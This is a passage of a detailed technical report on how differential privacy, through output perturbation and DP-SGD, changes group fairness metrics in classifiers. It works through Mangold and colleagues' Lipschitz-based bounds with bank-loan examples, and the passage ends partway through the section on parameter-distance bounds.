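# How differential privacy affects group fairness in classifiers

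## Differential privacy, group fairness and the comparison between them

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results that come from personal data. An algorithm meets the standard by adding random noise to its output, so that someone who studies the output can learn very little about any one person in the data. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology corporations and the US Census Bureau have deployed it successfully in recent years. In machine learning the output is usually a trained model, often a classifier, which assigns each case to a class. A bank's classifier, for example, might sort loan applicants into those who will repay and those who will default.

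The noise that differential privacy adds reduces a classifier's accuracy, and can reduce it more for some people than for others. Group fairness requires a classifier to treat demographic groups alike by some stated measure, such as the rate at which it approves applicants. A bank might train a model that approves women and men at equal rates, add noise to protect the customers in its records, and find that the two rates now differ. The questions are how large the difference can get and when we can prove in advance that it will be small.

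### What differential privacy guarantees

Call two datasets neighbours if they have the same number of records and differ in exactly one of them. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with ε read "epsilon" and δ "delta", if for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness, since the data are fixed. Because the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, it protects each person even against an attacker who already knows all the other records.

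Consider a person with a yes-or-no secret who reports the truth with probability 73% and the opposite with probability 27%. The ratio of the two probabilities is e, or about 2.72, so this algorithm satisfies differential privacy with epsilon = 1 and delta = 0. Hearing "yes" multiplies an observer's odds that the true answer is yes by e, which raises 50% confidence to 73%, or 1% to 2.7%. That factor is the limit for any algorithm with epsilon = 1 and delta = 0. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) states the general rule: an attacker's odds of guessing right about a person can shift by no more than a factor of e^ε because that person took part, and they often shift by much less.

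The factor grows quickly with epsilon. An observer who starts at even odds can reach at most 52.5% confidence at epsilon = 0.1, but 99.3% at epsilon = 5, which offers hardly any protection in the worst case. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) point out in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* that the literature recommends values below 1 but practitioners use larger ones. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) used epsilon = 5 for most of their fairness experiments in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. The formal guarantee at such values is weak, but they give more protection in practice than it suggests because real attackers seldom reach the worst case.

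*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes another form of the guarantee, as a limit on a statistical test. Suppose an attacker examines a published model and tests whether the training data contained Alice's record or somebody else's in its place. Differential privacy forces the test to have many false alarms or many misses. At epsilon = 1, an attacker who tolerates false alarms 5% of the time will detect Alice's record at most 13.6% of the time (e times 5%), plus delta.

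Delta loosens the guarantee by a small absolute amount. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) interpret delta as the probability that the plain epsilon guarantee fails, and prefer it to be smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. This threshold matters because an algorithm that picks one record at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with epsilon = 0 and delta = 1/n, even though it exposes someone's record every time it runs.

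Epsilon values are not always directly comparable across papers, because some authors, including Pathiraja and Reiter, define neighbours by adding or removing a record instead of replacing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so with delta = 0, a guarantee of epsilon under their definition is only a guarantee of 2 × epsilon under the replacement definition. Processing a private output afterwards does not weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again, so predictions from a private classifier have the same protection as its parameters.

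### Sensitivity and Gaussian noise

To hide one record, the noise has to be large compared with what one record can do. Sensitivity measures the latter. It is the most that a computed quantity A can change when one record in the data changes:

Δ = max ‖A(D) − A(D′)‖, over all neighbours D and D′,

where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. The average of n numbers between 0 and 1 has sensitivity 1/n, because replacing one number moves the total by at most 1.

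The Gaussian mechanism publishes A(D) plus normally distributed noise, drawn independently for each coordinate, with mean zero and standard deviation

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For an average over 10,000 people, with epsilon = 0.5 and delta = one in a million, the square root is 5.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.001. A statistics office might publish 0.621 where the true average is 0.620. Halving epsilon doubles the noise. Delta has much less effect, since cutting it a further millionfold raises the noise by only about 40%. The standard proof of the formula covers epsilon below 1, and larger values need other calculations.

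### Two ways to train a private classifier

Output perturbation applies this method to a whole model. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, developed it for classifiers such as logistic regression, which are trained by minimising a loss (a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions, averaged over the data). With Gaussian noise, the procedure is as follows.

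1. Minimise the training loss without any privacy. The result is the non-private reference model.
2. Work out the sensitivity of that minimiser, meaning how far the best parameters can move when one record changes.
3. Draw Gaussian noise for every parameter, with σ from the formula above.
4. Publish the parameters plus the noise, and keep the original secret.

Everything hangs on the second step. Chaudhuri and colleagues noted that the exact minimiser is not private for any epsilon, and that its sensitivity may be quite high. Their remedy is a regulariser, a term in the loss that penalises large parameters and makes the loss strongly convex: it curves upward at least at a fixed rate μ in every direction, so it has a single minimum and no one record can drag that minimum far. If no record's feature vector is longer than 1 and the slope of the loss never exceeds 1, the sensitivity is at most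 2/(nμ). With 10,000 records and μ = 0.01 that is 0.02, and at epsilon = 0.5 and delta = one in a million each parameter receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.21. With 100,000 records the figure falls to 0.021. (Their original noise was not Gaussian. It had a density that falls off exponentially with length, which gives delta = 0.)

Neural networks do not fit this scheme. Their loss has no single minimum, and Abadi and colleagues observed that researchers generally have no useful, tight limit on how much the final parameters depend on one record. Adding enough noise to cover the worst case would make the model useless. They instead added noise during training, in a procedure now called differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a small random batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in parameter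 space in which the loss on those records rises fastest) and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. DP-SGD modifies the gradient before each move.

1. Start from random parameters.
2. Form a batch by including each of the N records with probability L/N, so that a batch holds L records on average.
3. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch separately.
4. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a set limit C, the clipping norm, shrink it to length C and keep its direction.
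5. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation z · C to every coordinate, and divide by L. The number z is the noise multiplier.
6. Step against the result, return to the second step, and after T rounds publish the final parameters.

Clipping limits each record's influence, as strong convexity does in output perturbation. No record can contribute a vector longer than C, so the sum has a known sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism applies to each round. The privacy losses from all the rounds must then be combined. Simply adding them would give a bound too large to be useful, and much of the paper's contribution was a tighter method of accounting. For the same training run, with batches of 1% of the data, z = 4, 10,000 rounds and delta = 10⁻⁵, the new method gave a guarantee of epsilon = 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method.

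The name DP-SGD also covers a simpler variant without clipping. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version that adds noise to the gradient of one random record per round. Instead of clipping, the paper assumes that the loss never produces a gradient above a fixed length.

### Four measures of group fairness

In the definitions below, Y is a person's true label, Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, G is the person's group, and 1 is the favourable label. Demographic parity holds when the classifier predicts the favourable label at the same rate in every group, meaning Pr[Ŷ = 1 | G] does not depend on G. Equality of opportunity requires equal rates only among people whose true label is favourable, meaning Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G] does not depend on G. Equalized odds also requires equal rates of Ŷ = 1 among people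 with Y = 0. Accuracy parity requires the share of correct predictions, Pr[Ŷ = Y | G], to be the same in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equality of opportunity and equalized odds.

Suppose a bank's classifier has judged 100 applicants from each of two groups, and that the true outcomes later come to light.

| | Group A | Group B |
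|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 32 |
| Would repay, refused | 6 | 8 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 6 |
| Would default, refused | 30 | 54 |

The four metrics follow by counting.

| Metric | Rate compared | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | approved, of all | 64/100 = 64% | 38/100 = 38% | 26 points |
| Equality of opportunity | approved, of those who would repay | 54/60 = 90% | 32/40 = 80% | 10 points |
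| Equalized odds | as above, and approved, of those who would default | 90% and 10/40 = 25% | 80% and 6/60 = 10% | 10 and 15 points |
| Accuracy parity | correct, of all | 84/100 = 84% | 86/100 = 86% | −2 points |

To express equalized odds as a single number, Demelius and colleagues take the larger of the two differences, which is 15 points here. The last row has the opposite sign from the others because the classifier is slightly more accurate for group B, even though it approves group A much more often. A study that reports only accuracy parity can therefore miss a large demographic parity gap, and vice versa.

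Researchers disagree about which metric is right. Hardt and colleagues call demographic parity seriously flawed for two reasons. It allows a bank to approve qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. It can also rule out a perfect classifier. In the example above, approving exactly the applicants who would repay means approving 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which is a gap of 20 percentage points even though the classifier makes no errors. That classifier satisfies equality of opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy parity. But these three metrics all treat the recorded outcome Y as the truth, which is a poor assumption if past discrimination shaped the records.

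Mangold and colleagues also compare each group with the whole population instead of with the other group. The overall approval rate in the example is 51%, so their demographic parity value would be +13 points for group A and −13 for group B, each half the size of the 26-point gap. If the groups were unequal in size, the two values would differ in magnitude, but with two groups both conventions always agree on whether a gap exists and which group it favours.

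### How fair a model is, and what privacy changed

The value of a metric for one model is that model's fairness level. The privacy-induced change is the private model's level minus the level of its non-private reference model. People often run the two together, asking whether differential privacy is "fair" when they could mean either. Take two banks and their demographic parity gaps:

| | Gap without privacy | Gap with privacy | Privacy-induced change |
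|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 20 points | 19 points | −1 point |
| Second bank | 1 point | 6 points | +5 points |

The first bank's private model is very unequal, but privacy had almost no effect on that, and removing the noise would make the model slightly more unequal. At the second bank, privacy made the model considerably less equal, but it is still far closer to parity than either model at the first. A regulator who cares about outcomes should therefore worry about the first bank, while an engineer choosing a privacy method should look at the second.

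A classifier may therefore be unfair even if privacy changes its fairness only slightly, as Mangold and colleagues say of their own result. Nor does a large change mean the private model is unfair, since enough noise can push a model toward refusing everyone, which is useless but leaves no gap in demographic parity, equality of opportunity or equalized odds. In the example above, refusing everyone would still leave an accuracy gap of 20 points, because 40 of group A and 60 of group B would default.

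Because the gap is signed, a move from +3 points to −3 counts as a privacy-induced change of 6 points, even though the inequality is the same size and only the favoured group has switched. The size of a gap can never change by more than the signed gap does, so a limit on the privacy-induced change also limits how much worse the inequality can get.

The comparison also needs a specific reference model. When the loss is strongly convex, the obvious choice is its unique minimiser. A neural network has no unique minimiser, so the experimenter has to choose a non-private training run as the reference, with a particular learning rate, batch size and other settings.

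### Why noise changes borderline decisions

A linear classifier multiplies a person's features x by its parameters θ and approves if the score θ·x is above zero. The decision boundary is where the score is exactly zero. Output perturbation adds a noise vector to θ, which changes the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖. The decision flips only if that amount is larger in magnitude than the original score and has the opposite sign. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, derive the exact probability that the private model approves x as Φ(θ·x / (σ‖x‖)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the score is three standard deviations from zero, the decision flips in about one in 740 draws of the noise. At half a standard deviation it flips in 31% of draws, and on the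 boundary approval and rejection are equally likely. So the people whose decisions depend on the draw are nearly all close to the boundary relative to σ‖x‖. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues caution that a person with large feature values can have a confident score and still be at risk. Every fairness metric above is a count of decisions, so it can change only when some of these decisions flip.

### A theorem and a set of reports that seem to disagree

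Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, reported that neural networks trained with DP-SGD lose much more accuracy on underrepresented groups than on other groups. In a review of later work, Demelius and colleagues found that most studies report a negative effect on fairness. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) adds theoretical support. It derives limits on a small DP-SGD-trained network's loss on each group, and attributes the unequal harm to clipping, imbalanced data and differences between the groups' features.

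Yet Mangold and colleagues prove that the change caused by privacy is bounded for all four metrics and both training procedures, and that the bound shrinks toward zero as the training set grows. A bank with data on many customers could cite this theorem as reassurance, but its critics could point to many experiments in which privacy made an unequal model more unequal.

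## Why similar models have similar group fairness

Mangold and colleagues prove their bound by first showing that two classifiers with nearly the same parameters must have nearly the same fairness levels, and then working out how far privacy moves the parameters. The first result does not depend on privacy. It holds for any two models h and h′ of the same type, so it also applies when a bank retrains its classifier on another month of data or rounds the parameters to save memory.

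An applicant's score changes smoothly as the model's parameters change, but the decision flips when the score crosses zero. If many applicants crossed zero at once, a fairness metric could jump, so the proof bounds how many can cross.

### Fairness metrics as weighted accuracies

Each of the four metrics, when it compares one group with the whole population, has the form

F = C₀ + C₁ · acc₁ + C₂ · acc₂ + …

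Each acc is the share of correct predictions in one cell of the population, such as the members of group A who would repay. The constant C₀ and the weights depend on the population but not on the classifier. Mangold and colleagues take this form from *FairGrad* (2022), a training method that adjusts each group's weight according to whether the model currently favours that group.

Accuracy parity fits the form directly. In a talk about the paper, Mangold and colleagues illustrated it with ten squirrels, five of them red. The non-private model misclassified only one squirrel, which was not red, so its accuracy on red squirrels was 10 percentage points above its overall accuracy of 90%. The private model also misclassified only one squirrel, but that one was red, so its accuracy on red squirrels was 10 points below its overall accuracy. Two changed predictions moved the metric by 20 points without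 changing overall accuracy. The proof therefore has to treat each cell separately.

Equality of opportunity uses the approval rate among people who would repay. Approving them is a correct prediction, so this rate is the model's accuracy on them. Equalized odds also uses the approval rate among people who would default. Approving them is an error, so that rate is 1 minus the model's accuracy on them.

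Demographic parity takes more work, since it ignores the true label altogether. Write acc(1, A) for the accuracy among members of group A who would repay and acc(0, A) for the accuracy among those who would default. Let π_A be the share of group A that would repay. The classifier approves two kinds of people in group A: those who would repay and whom it judges correctly, and those who would default and whom it judges wrongly. So

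approval rate of A = π_A · acc(1, A) + (1 − π_A) · (1 − acc(0, A)).

The same formula holds for group B. The population's rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the population, q_A and q_B. Subtracting the population's rate from A's rate and collecting terms gives the weights below. The last column applies them to the bank from the earlier example, where 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay and the groups are the same size. The paper derives the weights, while the bank's numbers are an added illustration.

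| Term | Weight | Value for the bank | Accuracy at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | π − π_A, where π is the population's repayment rate | −0.1 | |
| acc(1, A) | π_A · (1 − q_A) | 0.3 | 90% |
| acc(0, A) | −(1 − π_A) · (1 − q_A) | −0.2 | 75% |
| acc(1, B) | −π_B · q_B | −0.2 | 80% |
| acc(0, B) | (1 − π_B) · q_B | 0.3 | 90% |

The sum is −0.1 + 0.27 − 0.15 − 0.16 + 0.27 = 0.13, which matches the 13 points found earlier by counting approvals. Accuracy among A's defaulters has a negative weight because a model that correctly refuses more of them approves fewer members of group A.

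The derivation works only with two labels, because then a wrong prediction about a defaulter must be an approval. Suppose the bank adds a third label, "send to a human reviewer", and makes errors on 10% of the defaulters in group A. It might approve all the misclassified defaulters or send them all to a reviewer. The accuracies are the same in both cases but the approval rates differ, so no choice of weights could recover the approval rate from the accuracies.

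### The confidence margin

The confidence margin measures how close a person's prediction is to changing. The model gives every label y a score h(x, y) for a person with features x, and predicts the label with the highest score. The margin ρ(h, x, y) is the score of the true label minus the highest score among the other labels. If the bank's model scores an applicant 2.0 for "repay" and 0.5 for "default", the margin is +1.5 if the applicant would in fact repay and −1.5 if not. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. This definition is standard in learning theory. *Multi-class SVMs* (2015) also uses it, but counts a margin of exactly zero as an error, whereas Mangold and colleagues break ties at random.

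With two labels, the true label affects only the sign of the margin, so a bank can compute the margin's size even for an applicant whose outcome it will never learn.

Mangold and colleagues then assume that the margin is Lipschitz in the model, which means that it cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the parameters move:

|ρ(h, x, y) − ρ(h′, x, y)| ≤ L · ‖h − h′‖.

Here ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between the two models, normally the Euclidean distance between their parameters. L may differ from person to person, but for each person the same L must work for every pair of models of the type in question.

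For linear models, the paper gives each label its own parameter vector W_y and sets h(x, y) = W_y · x. Moving the parameters changes the true label's score by at most ‖x‖ times the distance moved, and the highest rival score by at most the same amount, so L = 2‖x‖. This constant is slightly larger than necessary, because a movement of length 1 cannot change both vectors by a full unit. A short calculation that is not in the paper lowers it to √2 · ‖x‖. For the two-label classifier described earlier, which has a single parameter vector θ, the margin is θ·x or its negative, so L = ‖x‖.

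The ratio |ρ|/L is the person's safe distance in parameter space. No model closer to h than this can change whether the person is classified correctly. Under the single-vector classifier, an applicant with a score of 0.6 and a feature vector of length 2 has a safe distance of 0.3. This figure is exact, because moving the parameters by 0.3 in the direction opposite x brings the score to zero, and no shorter movement can. An applicant with the same score and a feature vector of length 6 has a safe distance of only 0.1.

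Mangold and colleagues call the assumption "not very restrictive", and many models do satisfy it. It holds if the gradients of the scores are bounded, or if they are continuous and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded region, so it covers smooth deep neural networks. But L can be very large for such networks. For example, a toy network (not one from the paper) that multiplies a single input x by ten weights in a row, each between −2 and 2, has an L of √10 · 2⁹ · |x|, or about 1,600 times |x|. The theorem applies to this network, but the safe distances it gives would be tiny.

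Even for linear models, L describes the worst direction in which the parameters could move. If they move at right angles to x, the score does not change at all. In an appendix, Mangold and colleagues refine L by replacing x with its projection onto the direction of the change, but using this refinement requires knowing both models. The difference can be large when the change is random noise. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of p parameters moves the model a distance of about σ√p, while a single-vector classifier's score for x typically moves by only about σ‖x‖. So L times the distance overstates the typical change in score by a factor of about √p, or ten for a model with 100 parameters. (This comparison, too, is an addition to the paper.)

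### From margins to accuracy

Theorem 3.1 of the paper limits how much accuracy can differ between two models within any part of the population. Let E be any event, such as "belongs to group A and would repay", and let Ŷ and Ŷ′ be the predictions of h and h′. Then

|Pr[Ŷ = Y | E] − Pr[Ŷ′ = Y | E]| ≤ 𝔼[L/|ρ| | E] · ‖h − h′‖,

where 𝔼[· | E] is the mean over the people in E and ρ is the margin under h. The proof has three steps. Write d for the distance ‖h − h′‖.

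1. Going from h to h′ changes a person's margin by at most L · d. If |ρ| is larger than that, the margin keeps its sign, and a correct prediction stays correct or a wrong one stays wrong. Correctness can change only for people with |ρ| ≤ L · d, whose safe distance is at most d.
2. The accuracy within E cannot change by more than the share of people in E whose correctness changes. It therefore changes by at most Pr[|ρ|/L ≤ d | E]. Call this probability the share within reach.
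3. The condition |ρ|/L ≤ d is the same as L/|ρ| ≥ 1/d. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean m is at least a with probability no greater than m/a. Applying it to L/|ρ| with a = 1/d shows that the share within reach is at most d times the mean of L/|ρ|.

Markov's inequality is simple arithmetic. If 10% of people had a value of 50 or more, they alone would bring the mean to at least 5.

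In deriving the share within reach as a limit on changes in accuracy, Mangold and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result. A group's accuracy can fall only if the other model misclassifies people whom h classifies correctly, and rise only if it correctly classifies people whom h gets wrong. Suppose h classifies 3% of a group correctly by a small margin and 1% wrongly by a small margin. The group's accuracy can then fall by at most 3 percentage points or rise by at most 1. The paper combines the two limits into one, which here would allow a change of 4 points in either direction.

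We can also avoid the restriction to two labels, though the paper does not mention this, because the theorem's proof does not require Y to be the real outcome. If we treat "approve" as everyone's true label, the accuracy in group A becomes A's approval rate, and the theorem limits how much that rate can change for any number of labels. The margin becomes the score for "approve" minus the highest other score. With two labels, its absolute value is the same as before.

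### The constant for each fairness metric

Moving from accuracy to fairness takes little more than addition. Compare F for the two models. C₀ is the same in both and cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of changes in accuracy. In the worst case all of these changes push F the same way, so we add up their sizes and apply Theorem 3.1 to each cell. This gives Theorem 3.2:

|F_k(h) − F_k(h′)| ≤ χ_k(h) · ‖h − h′‖, with χ_k(h) = |C₁| · m₁ + |C₂| · m₂ + …

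The index k identifies the group, m₁, m₂ and so on are the means of L/|ρ| in the cells, and χ_k is the pointwise Lipschitz constant. The average of |F_k| over all groups, which can serve as a summary of fairness, changes by at most the average of the χ_k times the distance between the models.

Mangold and colleagues conclude that a small change to a model cannot make it much less fair, and that making an unfair model much fairer requires a substantial change. For example, if the bank's χ for group A were 2, removing the group's 13-point advantage would require moving the parameters by at least 0.065.

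Corollary 3.3 lists simpler constants for each metric. In the table, m(all) is the mean of L/|ρ| over everyone, m(g) is the mean in group g, and m(y, g) is the mean among people in group g with true label y.

| Metric | Constant in Corollary 3.3 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | m(all) |
| Accuracy parity for group g | m(all) + m(g) |
| Demographic parity for group g, two labels | m(all) + m(g) |
| Equality of opportunity for group g | m(1) + m(1, g), where m(1) covers everyone with the favourable label |
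| Equalized odds for label y and group g | m(y) + m(y, g), where m(y) covers everyone with label y |

Accuracy parity and demographic parity have the same constant because, with two labels, every decision that changes goes from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct.

According to the paper, these constants follow from putting the weights into Theorem 3.2, but the exact weights give smaller constants. Each member of group g counts twice in F, once in the group's rate and once in the population's rate. These two contributions have opposite signs and partly cancel, but the corollary adds their magnitudes. For accuracy parity and demographic parity, the excess is 2 · q_g · m(g), where q_g is the group's share of the population. The corollary is still correct, since a larger upper bound is also valid, but it is weaker than necessary.

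### An example with two equal groups

In an example that is not from the paper, the bank discussed earlier has two groups of equal size and replaces its classifier h with a nearby one. Given the distance between the two classifiers, at most 4% of decisions in group A and 10% in group B can flip.

When the groups are the same size, A's metric is half of A's approval rate minus half of B's. A's rate can change by at most 0.04 and B's by at most 0.10, so the metric can change by at most ½ · 0.04 + ½ · 0.10 = 0.07. The demographic parity weights give the same bound. The weights on group A's two cells contribute 0.02 and those on group B's contribute 0.05, whatever the mix of repayers and defaulters among the borderline applicants.

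The corollary bounds the change in group A's metric by 0.11, the sum of the share within reach in the whole population (0.07) and the share within reach in group A (0.04). For group B, the bound is 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.17, even though B's metric is exactly the negative of A's and neither can change by more than 0.07.

The gap between the two groups is twice A's metric, so it can change by up to 14 points. It starts at 26 points and must end between 12 and 40.

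The gap is unlikely to reach either end of that range. It rises to 40 points only if every borderline applicant in group A moves from refusal to approval and every one in group B moves from approval to refusal. A new model can do this if the groups differ in their features, for instance if it puts more weight on home ownership and the borderline applicants in group A mostly own homes. If the bank only raises its threshold, all the flips are from approval to refusal. If all the borderline applicants were approved before, A's rate would fall by 4 points and B's by 10, so the gap would widen by 6 points instead of 14.

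### Pointwise and uniform constants

The Lipschitz constant χ_k(h) is "pointwise", meaning that its value depends on the model h. It limits the change in fairness between h and any other model h′, near or far. A uniform Lipschitz constant would be a single number valid for every pair of models.

A small example (again not from the paper) shows that no uniform constant can exist for linear classifiers. Multiplying all the bank's parameters by a tiny positive number t shrinks every score but keeps its sign, so every decision stays the same and the gap is still +26 points. Reversing the sign of all these scaled parameters flips every decision (if nobody is exactly on the boundary), so the approval rates become 36% and 62% and the gap becomes −26 points. The two scaled models are only 2t‖θ‖ apart, but their gaps differ by 52 points, so the change in the gap per unit of distance grows without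 limit as t approaches zero.

The pointwise constant χ_k correctly accounts for the scale of the parameters. Multiplying the parameters by t < 1 multiplies the margins by t and does not change L, so χ_k grows by a factor of 1/t. A regulariser that keeps the parameters small can therefore raise χ_k, even though it makes the trained model less sensitive to a change in one record.

A uniform constant becomes possible if we smooth out the jump in the decision. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) proves one for a smoothed function of the classifier, valid for every pair of parameter settings. The constant is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the smoothing parameter, not the privacy parameter, so it goes to infinity as the smoothed function approaches a hard yes-or-no decision.

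Theorem 3.2 holds for any two models, so either one can be h. We can compute the constant from whichever model we have, or use the smaller of the two constants if we have both.

### When the mean is infinite

Theorem 3.1 requires the mean of L/|ρ| to be finite. The main text states this condition for h′, but the appendix states it for h, the model whose margins appear in the bound. The proof requires the appendix's version. If the mean is infinite, the inequality still holds but places no limit on the change in accuracy.

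This happens in ordinary cases. Suppose L = 1 for everyone and the sizes of the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean of 1/|ρ| is the integral of 1/r from 0 to 1, which is infinite because the few people with margins very close to zero contribute enormous values. But the share of people with a margin below r is r, so moving the parameters by 0.01 can change the predictions of at most 1% of people, and accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. Fairness therefore still changes at a limited rate here, although Markov's inequality fails to show it.

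The constant in Theorem 3.2 is also infinite whenever the density of the safe distances near zero stays above some positive number, as in logistic regression on two or more normally distributed features. So the constant is infinite for many smooth populations, even though their fairness behaves well. Neither this observation nor the example with evenly spread margins comes from the paper.

The problem is less visible on a finite dataset. Mangold and colleagues note that their theorems also hold when the means and accuracies are computed over a sample, and a sample mean of L/|ρ| is finite unless somebody is exactly on the boundary. But if the true mean is infinite, the sample mean does not converge as the sample grows. With evenly spread margins, it rises roughly as the natural logarithm of the number of people, which is about 9 for ten thousand people and 14 for a million.

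A limit computed on a sample also applies only to the people in that sample. To extend it to the wider population, Mangold and colleagues add a term for sampling error, which is larger for small groups and for more flexible types of model. For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, which they use, implies that a group's accuracy measured on 1,000 people is within 4.3 percentage points of its true value with 95% probability, or within 0.43 points if measured on 100,000 people. A bank with few customers in one group may be less certain about the fairness of its current model than about the effect of a small change to it.

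The step before Markov's inequality gives a better condition than a finite mean. If, for some number κ and every r, the share of people with a safe distance below r is at most κ · r, then the accuracy changes by at most κ · d. With evenly spread margins and L = 1, κ is 1.

*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses a similar condition, called the "margin assumption", to study how fast classifiers can learn. Under this assumption, the probability of 0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ t is at most C₀ · t^α for every t, where η(X) is the true probability that a person with features X has label 1. A large α means that few people have η(X) close to ½. With α = 1 the condition has the same form as the one above, but η describes the population, while ρ describes one model's scores. For example, if the features determine with certainty who will repay, η(X) is always 0 or 1, but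 a crude linear model could still place thousands of applicants close to its own boundary.

### Tighter versions of the bound

Mangold and colleagues tighten the bound in Remark B.2. If a person's |ρ| is above L · d, the correctness of their prediction cannot change between the two models, so we can count L/|ρ| as zero for that person before taking the mean. If everyone's margin is above this threshold, the tightened bound is exactly zero, while Theorem 3.1 as stated still gives a positive number.

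Truncation does not help with an infinite mean, since the trouble comes from people with margins near zero and these are the people it keeps. Remark B.1 deals with that problem by replacing Markov's inequality with a Chernoff bound, which applies the same reasoning to an exponential. For any t ≥ 0,

Pr[|ρ|/L ≤ d | E] ≤ e^(t·d) · 𝔼[e^(−t·|ρ|/L) | E],

and we choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. The exponential inside the mean is never above 1, so the mean is always finite. At t = 0 the right-hand side is 1, and the best choice of t can only improve on that.

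The table below compares the bounds for four possible distributions of safe distances between 0 and 1. The distance between the models is 0.01, and the figures were calculated for this report.

| Share of people with a safe distance below r | Share within reach | Theorem 3.1 | Truncated | Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √r (crowded near the boundary) | 10% | infinite | infinite | 21% |
| r (evenly spread) | 1% | infinite | infinite | 2.7% |
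| r² (sparse near the boundary) | 0.01% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Evenly spread from 0.1 to 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, no bound proportional to the distance is possible, because dividing the distance by 100 divides the share of people within reach by only 10. Fairness can therefore change very quickly close to this model. In the third row, Theorem 3.1 applies, but its bound is 200 times the share within reach.

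For their experiments, Mangold and colleagues combine truncation with the Chernoff bound. At its tightest, the combined bound equals the share of people with |ρ|/L ≤ d, though the paper leaves out the algebra that shows this. Only these people contribute after truncation, and each contributes e^(t·(d − |ρ|/L)), which is at least 1 and grows with t. The bound is therefore tightest as t goes to zero, where each contribution approaches 1. A practitioner who knows d can skip the exponentials and count the people whose margins are at most L · d.

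Theorem 3.1 is still useful for theory because its bound is the product of two separate factors, the distance and a constant that depends on the model. Any result about how the distance shrinks with more data therefore becomes a result about fairness. Counting people gives tighter bounds, but the count has to be repeated for every distance.

### Differences between groups

The constant for a single group's accuracy is that group's mean of L/|ρ|. If this mean is 2 in group A and 5 in group B, moving the parameters by 0.02 can change A's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points and B's by at most 10. Group B might have the larger mean because the model is less sure about its members, or because their feature vectors are longer, which raises L.

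Mangold and colleagues warn that the constants for fairness can also differ considerably from one group to another. The reasons are less obvious than for accuracy. The next table keeps the means at 2 and 5 but makes group A 90% of the population, and gives the constants for demographic parity. (These numbers are not from the paper.)

| | Group A (90%) | Group B (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of L/\|ρ\| | 2 | 5 |
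| Constant with exact weights | 0.7 | 6.3 |
| Constant in Corollary 3.3 | 4.3 | 7.3 |

With exact weights, B's constant is nine times A's because B is the smaller group, not because its margins are small. For two groups, the exact constant is (1 − q_g) times the sum of the two means, so swapping the means to give A 5 and B 2 would leave the constants at 0.7 and 6.3. The population's approval rate is mostly A's own rate, so A can never be far from it, while comparing B with the population is nearly the same as comparing B with A. The gap between A and B has a constant of 7 whichever group has the small margins. A group's own margins affect its exact constant when there are three or more groups, and they affect the constants in Corollary 3.3 for any number of groups.

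A larger constant allows a larger change but does not mean one will occur. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out within a group, and a group with many members near the decision boundary may by chance see few of them flip. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) cites work from 2021 showing that privacy can amplify disparities for groups closer to the boundary. Theorem 3.2 is compatible with that finding because it limits the size of the change for a given distance but not its direction.

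## How far the private model lies from the non-private one

Theorem 3.2 limits how much the fairness of two models can differ, given the distance between them. To apply it to privacy, a bank needs a bound on the distance between its published model and the reference model it keeps secret. Mangold and colleagues provide this bound for output perturbation in Lemma 4.1 and for DP-SGD without clipping in Lemma 4.2. Both bounds are of order √p/(nε), where p is the number of parameters and n the number of records, so ten times as much data makes them about ten times smaller.

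Both lemmas assume that the loss is μ-strongly convex and Λ-Lipschitz, so the gradient for any record has norm at most Λ.

### Output perturbation

The first step is to find the sensitivity of the minimiser. Let f be the average loss on the bank's data and g the average loss after one record changes, and let h₁ and h₂ be their respective minimisers.

1. The gradient of g is zero at h₂. Since f and g differ in only one record out of n, and no record's gradient is longer than Λ, the gradient of f at h₂ has length at most 2Λ/n.
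2. Strong convexity makes the gradient of f grow by at least μ per unit of distance from h₁. At h₂ its length is therefore at least μ‖h₁ − h₂‖.
3. Together these give ‖h₁ − h₂‖ ≤ 2Λ/(μn).

The first step can fail if the allowed parameters form a bounded set and the minimiser lies on its edge, where the gradient need not be zero. The paper's proof does not cover this case, but the same bound still holds because no small move from such a minimiser within the set lowers the loss to first order.

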